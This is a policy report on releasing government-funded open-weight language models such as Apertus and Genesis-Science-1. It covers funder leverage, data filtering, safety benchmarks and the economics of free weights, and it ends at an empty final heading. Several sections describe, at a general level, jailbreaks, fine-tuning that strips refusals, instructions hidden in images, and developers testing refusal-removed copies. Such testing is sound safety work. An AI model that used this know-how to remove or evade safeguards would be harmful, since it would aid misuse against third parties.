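# Release responsibility for open-weight AI models built with public money

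## Open-weight models and the governments that pay for them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, run and modify. Private companies make the best-known ones, but governments now pay for them too. Switzerland's public universities have published a family of language models called Apertus. The US Department of Energy and a private company, Arcee, are preparing a model for scientific research, and the European Union supports several projects with money and supercomputer time. These sponsors want models that laboratories, public offices and businesses can run themselves, without depending on an outside supplier. Once the files are public, however, the sponsor has no sure way to withdraw them. This raises the questions of what a government should check before release and who is responsible for any harm afterwards.

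### What a downloader receives

A language model turns a piece of text, the prompt, into a response. The response depends on the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Developers set these numbers through training, in which they run the model on vast quantities of text and adjust the numbers until the output improves. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, studied the publication of weights in 2024 under a presidential order. NTIA's *Background* chapter describes weights as values that a model learns in training, towards an objective that the developers specify. A model's size is its number of weights, also called parameters. The smaller Apertus model has 8 billion and the larger has 70 billion.

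Most people never handle weights. They use a model through a company's website or its API, which lets other programs send requests to the model, and the weights stay on the company's machines. The company can watch what people ask, limit how much they use and block an account. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, count these powers among the benefits of hosted access. They also list as drawbacks that the company can change the model without notice and that customers have to send it their data.

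Someone who runs the weights on their own computer avoids both the drawbacks and the supervision of a hosted service, which is much of the appeal for public bodies. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an announcement by the federal institute of technology in Lausanne (EPFL), reports that the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that American laboratories may need to keep one version of a model for years and run it inside their own systems. But the same privacy would protect a fraudster's prompts just as well as Ticino's documents.

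Running a large open-weight model is expensive, even if the download is free. Solaiman and colleagues priced the hardware for two such models in early 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers, even with its weights stored at reduced precision. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, needed about $256,000 worth of chips. A model with 8 billion parameters could run on a personal computer, so a hobbyist could run the smaller Apertus. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need thirteen H100s just to hold its weights. Users can rent such machines by the hour, which reduces the upfront cost but involves another company. NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. This matters for legal takedown requests because a data centre has an operator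 who can receive them.

### Changing a model after release

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. Researchers at EPFL, for instance, used Apertus as one of the starting points for MeditronFO, a framework for building medical language models. Fine-tuning a model takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a new one, and NTIA expected the gap to widen.

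Fine-tuning can also do damage. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are part of the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others surround the model, such as a filter that inspects each response before the user sees it. A company that hosts a model can keep its filters running, but a person who runs a downloaded copy decides whether to use any. Tampering means changing the weights to remove safeguards or add harmful abilities. NTIA warned that malicious users can fine-tune an open model to strip its safeguards and then pass on the altered version, which limits the value of the original safeguards. Users also get round the safeguards on closed models with cleverly worded prompts, and sometimes by fine-tuning through the company's own API, but the company can close their accounts.

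Some developers release fully open models, which means they publish the training data, code and documentation as well as the weights. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) object in *Apertus*, the technical report on the first Swiss models, that most models described as open come with weights alone, and that their makers often disclose little about the training data beyond its quantity. The Swiss team published its training code, data preparation scripts, evaluation tools and copies of the model saved at earlier stages of training. Outsiders can therefore check, for example, whether the team left out websites that had opted out of data collection.

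Genesis-Science-1, the American model, will be less open under current plans. The Department of Energy has promised to release the weights, a technical report and some public demonstration material, but not the training data. This difference affects how well outsiders can audit a model, but not whether anyone can retrieve the weights.

### From funder to downstream user

A publicly funded model involves four parties. The funder is the public body that provides money or computing time for it. The developer is the university, laboratory or company that trains and releases it. A hosting platform is a site where people download the weights. The largest, Hugging Face (2026), reported more than 2 million models and 11 million users in a submission to the US government. A downstream user is anyone who runs the model, modifies it or builds a product on it.

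Before publication, the funder and the developer have nearly all the control. The funder can set release conditions, which the developer must meet before publishing the weights. The developer chooses the training data, builds the safeguards, runs the tests and picks the licence. The developer and the platform together decide how users download the model. According to *Apertus v1.5 8B*, Swiss AI's documentation on the download page, users must log in, accept the licence and an acceptable use policy, and share a username and email address to download Apertus 1.5. They do not have to state a purpose on the form.

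After publication, most of that control passes to the downstream user. NTIA concluded that a developer who releases weights can neither withdraw access nor see how people use the model. Hugging Face can delete a page, but people who already have the files can share them by other routes. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to shut it down. A year after its launch, Apertus had passed four million downloads, according to Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Many of those will be repeat downloads by the same people or programs, so the figure is not a count of users, but it gives an idea of how widely copies may have spread.

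The developer can still publish a better version. The Swiss team updates its data filters when people ask for their personal data to be removed, and it promises new weights at least twice a year. It strongly advises users to download the new version every six months, since it supplies no output filter in the meantime, but users can ignore the advice. Hernández-Cano and colleagues similarly tell users to deploy Apertus only after extensive adaptation and further testing, and the Department of Energy leaves permissions, audit logs and other controls to the institution that runs the model. A canton or a national laboratory can follow such guidance, but the guidance will not restrain a person who downloaded the model to misuse it.

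One organisation can fill two of these roles. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) provided the computing time for Apertus and helped develop it. Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company, is a downstream user that offers Apertus to business customers on its platform. It has a service provider's usual powers over those customers there.

NTIA and Solaiman and colleagues wrote about open models in general, mostly with commercial ones in mind. Their account of copying applies unchanged to publicly funded models, since a file can be copied in the same way whoever paid for it. Public projects also have a government funder at the start of the chain, which can withhold something the developer needs.

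### How public money enters

How much a funder can demand depends on the form its support takes, and on when the developer receives it.

Research grants are often paid in instalments. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the Olmo models, and the chip company Nvidia is adding $77 million. According to AI Analytics' *Research Infrastructure*, a copy of the award record retrieved in June 2026, NSF had by then committed about $18 million of its share, and the award runs until July 2030. A funder in that position could attach release conditions to later payments. But NSF has less leverage than the size of its grant suggests, because Ai2 published Olmo 3 three months after the award began and Nvidia is supplying more than half of the money.

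A grant of supercomputer time works differently, because the developer uses it up in training. EPFL's *Apertus* records that CSCS invested more than 10 million GPU hours in Apertus and related models. A GPU hour is one hour's work by one of the chips used to train AI. A computing centre can refuse an allocation or halt one during training. After training, the developer has the weights, and the centre can bargain only with the prospect of another allocation. That prospect matters to the Apertus team because it plans regular new versions.

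A government that buys a model under contract can specify which tests it must pass before delivery, payment or publication. Genesis-Science-1 rests on a looser arrangement, at least as the partners describe it. Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) reports that the company has secured the computing power and will do the training, while government scientists choose the problems, supply data and judge the results. Neither Arcee nor the Department of Energy (2026) gave a price when announcing the project, so the department's leverage seems to lie more in its data and its scientists' approval than in cash. The department's contribution portal lists five gates in its formal review of outside data, including scientific fit and rights and handling (Department of Energy, 2026). These gates govern what goes into the model and set no conditions on the release of the weights.

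A funder offering a prize can set its terms before anyone enters. In an earlier European contest, the Large AI Grand Challenge, winners received supercomputer time to train a model of at least 30 billion parameters. They then had to release the model under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, according to *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The second option is useful because a team whose model turned out to be hazardous could have met the rule by publishing its findings instead.

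The successor contest is larger. EuroHPC JU (2026), which runs the EU's supercomputer network, announced that one winner would get up to 2.5% of the network's computing capacity for a year. The winner is EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The European Commission has already announced that the model "will be openly available" (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Whatever the contest rules permit, this promise will make it awkward to withhold the weights if a test goes badly.

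Finally, a government may own the developer. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, makes the Falcon models, and the publicly owned Barcelona Supercomputing Center makes Salamandra, a family of models built for Spanish and other European languages. A government that owns the laboratory can order it to test a model or delay a release. But the state is then checking its own work, often on a project it has advertised as a national achievement.

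### Current programmes

Public support is hard to compare across programmes because some funders report money and others report machine time. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium of universities, companies and computing centres, reports both. Its total budget is €37.4 million (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *OpenEuroLLM*), of which the EU contributes €20.65 million (Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, *OpenEuroLLM*). In 2025 the consortium also announced more than 10 million GPU hours on four public supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). Its main models for the EU's official languages were still in preparation then, and by March 2026 it had released small reference models for comparing languages (OpenEuroLLM, 2026).

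EuroLLM is a separate project, despite the similar name. The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B* reports that the project trained its 22-billion-parameter model on the same public network. The model covers 35 languages, according to CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe*.

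Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page lists the Olmo models made under the NSF award, and VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning* gives their sizes and licence, which is Apache 2.0. This standard licence allows commercial use and modification. Apertus has the same licence but adds a usage policy, and NTIA noted that such restrictions can be hard to enforce. CSCS (2026) dates the latest Apertus release to 24 July.

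| Model | Public support | Size (parameters) | Licence | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | ETH Board funding; over 10 million GPU hours from CSCS | 8 and 70 billion | Apache 2.0 plus usage policy | 1.5, July 2026 |
| Genesis-Science-1 (US) | Department of Energy data and expertise; no sum announced | About a trillion | Open weights; licence not announced | In development; release planned for 2026 |
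| Olmo (US) | $75 million from NSF, beside $77 million from Nvidia | 7 and 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | Olmo 3, November 2025; Olmo Hybrid 7B, March 2026 |
| EuroLLM (EU) | Time on EU supercomputers | 22 billion | Open source | EuroLLM-22B |
| OpenEuroLLM (EU) | €20.65 million; over 10 million GPU hours | 2 billion so far | Open data, code and weights | Reference models, by March 2026 |
| EUROPA (EU) | Up to 2.5% of EU supercomputer capacity for a year | Over 400 billion | Open source planned | Selected June 2026 |

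The released models in the table are modest in size, at 70 billion parameters or fewer. Imanol Schlag, a co-leader of Apertus, has said that the project is not trying to compete with the strongest private models. Genesis-Science-1 and EUROPA are much larger projects, and the Commission wants EUROPA to perform among the best in the field. Each sponsor announced an open release before its model existed.

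### Four decisions for a funder

A government that pays for an open-weight model would naturally start by testing the model as the developer built it. Because users can alter the weights, the government must also consider a tampering evaluation, which tests what the model can do after someone has deliberately modified it for misuse.

A government that pays for a model has to decide whether to publish its weights. Two options fall between full publication and secrecy. Staged release gives access to progressively larger groups of users, with checks between the steps. Controlled access lets approved people use a model without making its weights generally available. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) judged this choice by marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. It acknowledged that marginal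 risk is hard to measure, because most research covers models that have already been released, and evidence for withholding a model may arrive only after its release.

A government that funds an open-weight model has to decide what to monitor once copies are running on machines that neither it nor the developer can see. It also has to decide, preferably before the first download, who will investigate when something goes wrong, who will pay for a corrected version, how users will be told, and who will answer to the people harmed.

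## What Switzerland and the United States have asked of models they paid for

Switzerland has released two generations of Apertus, in September 2025 and July 2026. Long technical reports on both describe what the publicly funded team tested before it released the weights. The United States announced Genesis-Science-1 in July 2026 but had not released it by early December. The project so far consists of plans, which the government can still change.

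### The money behind Apertus

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, lead Apertus together with CSCS. CSCS provided at least 10 million GPU hours, and the ETH Board, which oversees the federal institutes, also supported the project. According to the first technical report, by EPFL and its partners, the team trained the models on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, using up to 4,096 GPUs at a time.

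CSCS supplied computing time, and EPFL and its partners also list CSCS staff among both the contributors and the advisers in the technical report on version 1.5. A funder this close to a project knows the model well and can notice problems during training. But it is poorly suited to act as an independent check, because blocking a release would mean overruling its own colleagues.

The first report also lists two advisers from Vischer, a Swiss law firm. Legal compliance was one of the project's main aims, and the team designed its data filters to satisfy the EU's AI Act even though Switzerland is not in the EU.

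### Filtering the training data

A website can post a robots.txt file listing the pages that automated crawlers should leave alone. AI developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect a page, so an owner's later objection doesn't affect text already collected. EPFL and its partners applied objections retroactively, according to their peer-reviewed paper on the first version. They took the million English-language domains that had contributed the most text to their sources, along with the top million in other languages, and looked up each one's robots.txt file as of January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, they deleted the blocked text from the whole collection, back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. If they could find no file for a site, they kept its text.

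The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. It trained classifiers to score text for toxicity in nine languages and deleted the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each. The training data spans 1,811 languages, so most got no toxicity screening. To limit memorization, the team left a random 2% of tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the model's weights. This largely prevented the model from reproducing passages word for word, even those that appeared 128 times in training.

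These measures mostly protect the people whose words or personal details are in the data, and do little to limit what a user might do with the model. A toxicity filter catches abusive language but would let through a paper on dangerous pathogens. The team had to test the model itself to find out whether it could help someone cause serious harm.

### Safety tests on the first version

The developers, EPFL and its partners, did not expect the model's built-in safeguards to hold because, they reasoned, anyone with the weights can undo them. They also held that whoever deploys the model is responsible for its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a model into breaking its rules.

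This division of labour makes sense for an organisation that runs Apertus as a service. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* describes the group as the official international deployer of Apertus. The group offers the smaller model in an online chat that requires no login, and it can filter the responses and watch for abuse, which the Swiss team cannot do for it. But a fraudster who downloads the weights is also a deployer, and he will not add defences against his own fraud. The risk in his case depends on how much the model can help him once its safeguards are gone.

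The team still measured how well the built-in safeguards worked, using HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The score is the percentage of attempts in which the model does what was asked, as judged by a second model, so lower is better. Apertus 70B scored 31.9 overall, with 10.3 on direct requests and 36.2 on requests that used human-written jailbreaks. These numbers are consistent with about five jailbreak attempts for every direct request, so the overall score mostly reflects the jailbreaks.

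By comparison, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored 38.8 and EuroLLM-22B, another publicly funded model, scored 8.0. Apertus was therefore somewhat harder to trick than a privately developed model of the same size that anyone could already download. EuroLLM's score suggests that a public project can do much better, but a model may score low either because it refuses or because it is too weak to follow a convoluted jailbreak and produce anything useful. These scores do not show how any of the three models would behave after tampering.

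The team also tested the model by hand for chemical, biological and other hazards from malicious users, and separately for misguided use. EPFL and its partners concluded that nothing they found warranted a delay, and they set up a public repository where people can report problems. In further tests they identified nine classes of harm, from enabling discrimination to responding inadequately to a person at risk of self-harm. These tests also revealed faults in existing evaluation tools, including one that wrongly flagged a response as toxic. Automatic scores depend on the accuracy of the software that assigns them, which is a reason to have people read some of the output as well.

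The developers of Apertus judged for themselves that nothing warranted a delay, and they may well have been right. EPFL and its partners acknowledge that fully open models are still less capable than other open-weight models, so a person looking for dangerous help already had stronger models to choose from. On that view, Apertus added little risk. But the argument depends on the model's capability, so the team has to make it again for each version.

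### What the team tested for version 1.5

Version 1.5 adds image and audio input and an optional thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. The larger model's score on a test of using software tools rose from 58.0 to 70.1. These abilities create new ways to misuse or trick the model, such as hiding instructions in a picture.

The main round of fine-tuning used about 3.7 million examples, of which only about 16,000 taught the model to refuse unsafe requests. EPFL and its partners explain that they concentrated safety training in later stages, most directly in one that trained the model to follow the published Apertus charter. The released 8-billion-parameter model went through that stage, but the 70-billion-parameter model did not. Skipping it does not seem to have made the larger model less safe overall. In a test of harmful requests paired with images, the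 larger model responded safely 71.5% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the smaller one, 82.0% for Google's Gemma 12B and 47.9% for EuroVLM, a European model.

The developers also published copies of the models from earlier stages of training, which researchers can use to see what each stage changed. Anyone can also download a copy that has not had the later safety training, without having to modify a model. A team that makes a fully open release therefore has even less reason to rely on refusals than one that releases only the final weights.

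The team ran six main safety benchmarks on text. It looked at three while adjusting the models and held back the other three as a check. This separation is useful because tuning a model towards a particular test can improve its score without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

| Benchmark | What it measures | How the team used it |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | Consulted during alignment |
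| ToxiGen | Handling of hateful text about minority groups | Consulted during alignment |
| WMDP | Knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons | Consulted, but not a target for improvement |
| HarmBench | Harmful responses to direct requests and jailbreaks | Held back |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Unexpected toxic text in English | Held back |
| PolygloToxicityPrompts | Unexpected toxic text in other languages | Held back |

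ToxiGen scores improved by 11.4% for the smaller model and 24.3% for the larger one compared with version 1.0. Both models also improved on BBQ, where the larger one scored best of all the models compared. The team did not try to lower the WMDP score, because the questions overlap with general scientific knowledge and a model that knew less virology would also be less useful to a doctor.

The manual evaluation came closest to a release condition. The team applied it to every candidate for release, and a single risk that was both severe and likely could block publication. The evaluation covered nuclear, chemical, biological, radiological and explosive weapons, along with insurgency, influence operations, child sexual abuse, cyberattacks and instructions hidden in images or audio. The testers also looked at disinformation, bad health advice and defamation of private individuals. They checked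 their list for gaps against risk frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks.

For each candidate, the team also made a version with the refusals removed, tested it, and gave outside evaluators access to it. This tampering evaluation follows from the reasoning behind the first release. However, removing refusals only exposes knowledge already in the model, and a determined user might also add new knowledge by fine-tuning it on specialist material. The team's account of its tests does not describe an attempt to do this.

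Outsiders can check only part of this work. EPFL and its partners provide the review report on request but keep the manual evaluation criteria private because the criteria could help a malicious user. That precaution is reasonable for prompts about weapons. There seems to be less reason to keep the threshold for blocking a release secret too, since a funder could state it in general terms without revealing test questions.

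The safety results also came late. The weights appeared on 24 July 2026. Swiss AI's download page listed several of the safety benchmarks but not the scores, which came in a technical report in October. EPFL's announcement described new features and users but did not mention safety tests. The team had done its manual evaluation before the release, but people who downloaded the model that summer could not check the results. If an outside expert had found a serious gap in the October report, thousands of copies could already have been in circulation.

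### Who supplies what for Genesis-Science-1

Genesis-Science-1 is part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to make American research and engineering twice as productive and effective within ten years. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported $320 million in public awards for scientific AI projects, largely at national laboratories. In July 2026 the department announced that partners had committed more than $800 million in support (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026), but neither figure is a budget for Genesis-Science-1.

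The division of work is clearer than the finances. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company will curate the training data and train, evaluate, and release the model. Scientists at the national laboratories will supply material, design evaluations, and validate the results. The material may include experimental data, records of supercomputer simulations, research software, and collections on chemistry and materials.

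Arcee could probably build a large open-weight model without the department. Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, reported that the company spent about $20 million on all its 2025 models, including one with 400 billion parameters. It has since raised $150 million or more, according to a source. The laboratories' data would be much harder to replace, so the department could attach release conditions to it.

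Arcee also has a commercial interest in publishing, because it has built its business on open weights. Its chief executive, Mark McQuade, wants American open models to catch up with Chinese ones. This does not mean that Arcee will test carelessly, but under the published plan it will conduct both the evaluation and the release, and the announcements do not name anyone who could stop the release.

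On 7 August the Department of Energy widened the project into the Genesis Open Models Initiative, with Genesis-Science-1 as its first model. It invited other organisations to contribute open-weight models, scientific data or versions adapted to particular fields. It asked that contributed models have "transparent provenance", meaning that others can tell where they came from. This requirement concerns a model's origins and sets no limit on what the model can do.

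### Screening the data and supervising the laboratories

The Department of Energy reviews outside contributions through five gates. The first four check whether an offer suits the scientific work, who holds the rights and how the material must be handled, whether experts and evaluations are ready, and whether the material will fit in technically. The fifth is the final selection. Applicants first describe what they have, why it matters, which experts can support it and on what terms others may use it, without sending any scientific material. The department governs the review, with advice from universities, laboratories and companies.

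In the first round, reviewers had two or three weeks to choose applicants and receive their data. Applications to supply data for the early stages of training closed on 14 August, and selected applicants had to deliver by 28 August. For later-stage material, such as worked examples and test tasks, the dates were 25 August and 14 September. The department expects further rounds every three months, so it could add questions about misuse to a later one.

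Material from the national laboratories must also pass the department's release review before Arcee can use it. This may be the project's most important protection against misuse so far, since it could keep sensitive documents out of the training data. But screening has two weaknesses as a substitute for testing the model. First, reviewers check documents before training, but a model may combine harmless facts from many documents into something hazardous. Second, Arcee is building Genesis-Science-1 on the next generation of its own Trinity models, so much of the model's knowledge may come from data the department never reviewed.

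The Department of Energy says that, inside the laboratories, the model will run approved tools in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what software can reach. It will not get blanket access to the department's systems. The system will record prompts, code changes and conclusions, and people will approve decisions that affect safety, security, publication or the use of resources.

These rules are sensible for an AI system that writes code and runs experiments on government computers. They will protect the laboratories from the model's mistakes and help scientists trace errors. But the rules apply to the system around the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without that system.

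### What the department has not published

As of early December 2026, there are no public release criteria for Genesis-Science-1 and no public plan to test the finished weights for misuse. Arcee said in July that it would release the model by the end of the year. FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models* (2026) described the model in August as under development, and there has been no public sign of a release since. The Energy Department or Arcee may have unannounced plans.

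The evaluations they have described measure usefulness. The model must carry research from plan to report, change course when the evidence changes, recover when a tool fails, and leave a record that another scientist can inspect. Experts will then judge whether the result is sound. A model could pass all these tests and still give dangerous advice to someone outside the laboratory. Getting better at planning and correcting chemistry experiments could also make it more helpful to a person with bad intentions.

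For the wider programme, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, promises open tools and benchmarks for robustness, scientific validity and safety. It does not mention Genesis-Science-1 or define safety, which could mean anything from accurate laboratory instructions to resistance to misuse. The legal research group LawAI saw the order that created the Genesis Mission as an opportunity to modernise oversight of dual-use research, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, and gave biotechnology as an example of a field that raises such concerns. The department lists biology among the fields in which it hopes open models will support new work.

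### Who decides, and on what evidence

The Swiss developers decided that Apertus was fit to release. They had benchmark scores and manual test results for both versions, and for version 1.5 they also gave outside evaluators access and examined copies of the model without refusal behavior. They present these tests as their own approach to safety, informed by published risk frameworks, and do not describe them as a condition set by CSCS or the ETH Board. EU law also put limited pressure on them, because the training compute was below the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A less careful team with the same funding might therefore have tested much less.

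The funder has been more visible in the American case. The Department of Energy has set rules for contributors and controls the release of its own data, and its scientists will help design the evaluations. Its published requirements mostly concern whether the data is suitable and whether the model does good science. The Swiss team placed fewer requirements on outside scientists than the department did, and more on the finished weights.

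The case for releasing Apertus also applies only partly to Genesis-Science-1. The Swiss models are modest in size and trail other open-weight models, so they probably add little to what a malicious user could already obtain. Genesis-Science-1 will have about a trillion parameters. Its general abilities may be no greater than those of existing Chinese models, but it will train on scientific work that other developers have never seen. The department has said it particularly wants research tasks that standard AI tests represent poorly. If the training succeeds, the model should be unusually good at those tasks, but standard tests could fail to show its advantage over existing models.

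The department is well equipped to find out. It runs 17 national laboratories, and its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, is already part of the Genesis Mission. A university team in Zurich or Lausanne has to find much of that expertise elsewhere. The department could ask Arcee for the finished model and a copy modified not to refuse requests, have its own specialists test both, and publish a summary before the weights are released.

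## The view that publicly funded weights should be published as a public good

Some campaigners and researchers hold that a government that pays for a model should publish its weights, so that the public can use what it paid for. They borrow the principle from software. In *Public Money?*, an open letter for its "Public Money? Public Code!" campaign, the Free Software Foundation Europe demands that publicly funded programs be free for anyone to use, study, share and improve, on the grounds that "Code paid by the people should be available to the people!" More than 39,000 people and 240 organisations have signed the letter.

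In *Artificial Intelligence and Free Software*, Sander and Ceballos (2022) extended the campaign to AI under the heading "Public Research? Public AI!" The European Commission's Open Source Strategy, published on 3 June 2026, could bring the principle into EU policy, according to FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), though much depends on implementation. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* asks the EU to support a family of open-source models as a shared foundation for AI in the public interest.

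Most governments that back language models publish the weights or plan to. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, published by Consensus Drift, Pablo Chavez counted 50 such projects outside the United States and China as of January 2026. Of these, 43 had released their weights in some open form or announced that they would. Only three were clearly closed, one of them an Omani model for internal government use.

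Weights are harder to study than code because nobody can read 70 billion numbers the way a programmer reads a program, line by line. A strict version of the campaign's demand would therefore require a fully open model. Genesis-Science-1 would not qualify, because its training data will stay private under current plans.

### The economics of a free copy

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everybody else. Model weights are non-rival, like a theorem and unlike a loaf of bread. If a hospital in Lyon downloads Apertus, translators in Ticino can still use it as before, and the extra copy costs little more than the bandwidth.

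Any price above that tiny cost excludes people who could have benefited from the model without making anyone else worse off. Suppose a model costs €4 million to train. A hundred large organisations would each pay up to €50,000 for it, and 900 small ones up to €2,000. A company that charges everyone the same price will ask for €50,000, collect €5 million and cover its costs. The small organisations go without, and €1.8 million of possible benefit is lost. At a price of €2,000, everyone would buy the model, but the company would collect only €2 million, half the cost of training. If a government pays for the training and publishes the weights, all 1,000 organisations can use the model. The total benefit is then €6.8 million, and the net gain rises from €1 million to €2.8 million.

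Real companies charge different customers different prices, so the waste is probably smaller than in this example. But they can charge only while they control the weights. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Takshashila Institution, 2026) makes this point about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to their best models and keep the weights. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that some laboratories that give weights away have trouble raising capital. The theory therefore predicts that private firms will invest too little in models they have to give away.

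Meta, Google, Nvidia and several Chinese companies have all released capable models for free, so that prediction is only partly right. A free model can help a company sell something else. Nvidia makes the chips that run these models, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of giving away the weights and selling the systems around them. Companies with such motives will release what suits their business, for as long as it does. The case for public money is strongest for work that companies have little reason to give away, such as covering small languages or publishing a complete record of the training data.

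Harm to other people must also be subtracted from the benefits. The victim of a fraud may never have downloaded the weights, and neither the fraudster nor the developer pays for the loss, which economists call an external cost. In the example, publishing the weights creates €1.8 million more benefit than selling access, so it is worthwhile only if the marginal risk is less than €1.8 million in expected harm. The training cost doesn't affect the comparison because it has already been spent in both cases.

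Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, and a rare disaster can make the decision whether to publish very unstable. The government should publish if a €5 billion disaster has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening, which is an expected harm of €500,000, but not if the chance is one in 1,000, which raises the expected harm to €5 million. Existing tests probably cannot tell those two probabilities apart.

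### Why a state might want open weights

When a government trains a model with tax money and then sells access to it, its citizens pay twice. A company can justify charging for a model by its need to recover the cost of training, but taxes have already covered that cost for the government.

Another argument for publishing weights is that it makes research easier to reproduce. If a company alters or retires a hosted model, nobody can exactly repeat the research that relied on it, but a laboratory with the weights can run the same version again. The Department of Energy wants Genesis-Science-1 to leave records complete enough for other researchers to reproduce its results. Publishing the weights would let outsiders attempt this, though they would also need the training data to reproduce the model itself.

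Public bodies also want models that no supplier can take away. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, tracks government-backed AI projects around the world. Its report *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that most countries take sovereignty over a model to mean being able to run, modify and govern it at home without relying on a foreign firm's API or licence, even if they didn't build it. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that Ticino's adapted version of Apertus translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout, even though Apertus lags well behind the best models in general.

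In June 2026, foreign customers saw how quickly the US government could cut off their access to an AI supplier. On 12 June, according to Lawfare, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. A foreign ministry that had built a service on either model would have lost that service overnight. The government had lifted the controls by 9 July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

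The day after the American order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model with open weights and advertised access without borders. That supply may not last either, because on 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri read the proposal as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long support for open-weight models.

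The draft is milder than that title suggests. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already in the public domain, including open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. A ministry can therefore keep a Chinese model it has already downloaded, but it can't be sure of getting the next one. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that in July Beijing had discussed stronger curbs on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, including barring public release.

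The supply of American open-weight models is also uncertain. Meta's Llama is the most common base among national models whose makers disclose what they built on. Consensus Drift reports that, after internal safety reviews, Meta judged its newer model, Muse Spark, unsuitable for open release in its current form. If private suppliers withdraw, a publicly funded model built from scratch becomes more valuable to other countries as well, since they can adapt it for much less than it would cost to train their own.

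Open weights still leave a country dependent on others for much of what it needs. For example, Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. But weights on a government's own machines protect it if a supplier changes its mind, because nobody can recall them. The US government cannot take Apertus away from Ticino. Critics worry about publishing weights for the same reason, since the Swiss government cannot take Apertus away from a criminal either.

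### American policy since 2024

In 2024, under President Biden, NTIA advised the government not to restrict the publication of weights for now, but to keep monitoring the evidence. Because marginal risk is hard to measure, NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* suggested collecting "leading indicators", or early warning signs. One was the ability of the best closed models, which open models would probably match within months or years. Officials could test a closed model to learn what open models might soon be able to do.

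NTIA left models with fewer than 10 billion parameters out of its report, though it recognised that small models might eventually match larger ones. The smaller Apertus model, released a year later, would have fallen outside the report's scope.

American policy has since moved from tolerating open weights to sponsoring them. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the NTIA report in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models. The Department of Energy is now helping to make one. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) points out that the US government still has no legal tools for regulating published weights. The June order applied to models whose weights Anthropic had not published.

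Some of the monitoring has survived. By August 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models, according to Just Security (2026). But testing rivals' models after release does not settle whether the government should publish its own. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes the risks of open-weight models as largely unaddressed, even while Washington treats the models as a strategic asset.

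### Leaving the field to others

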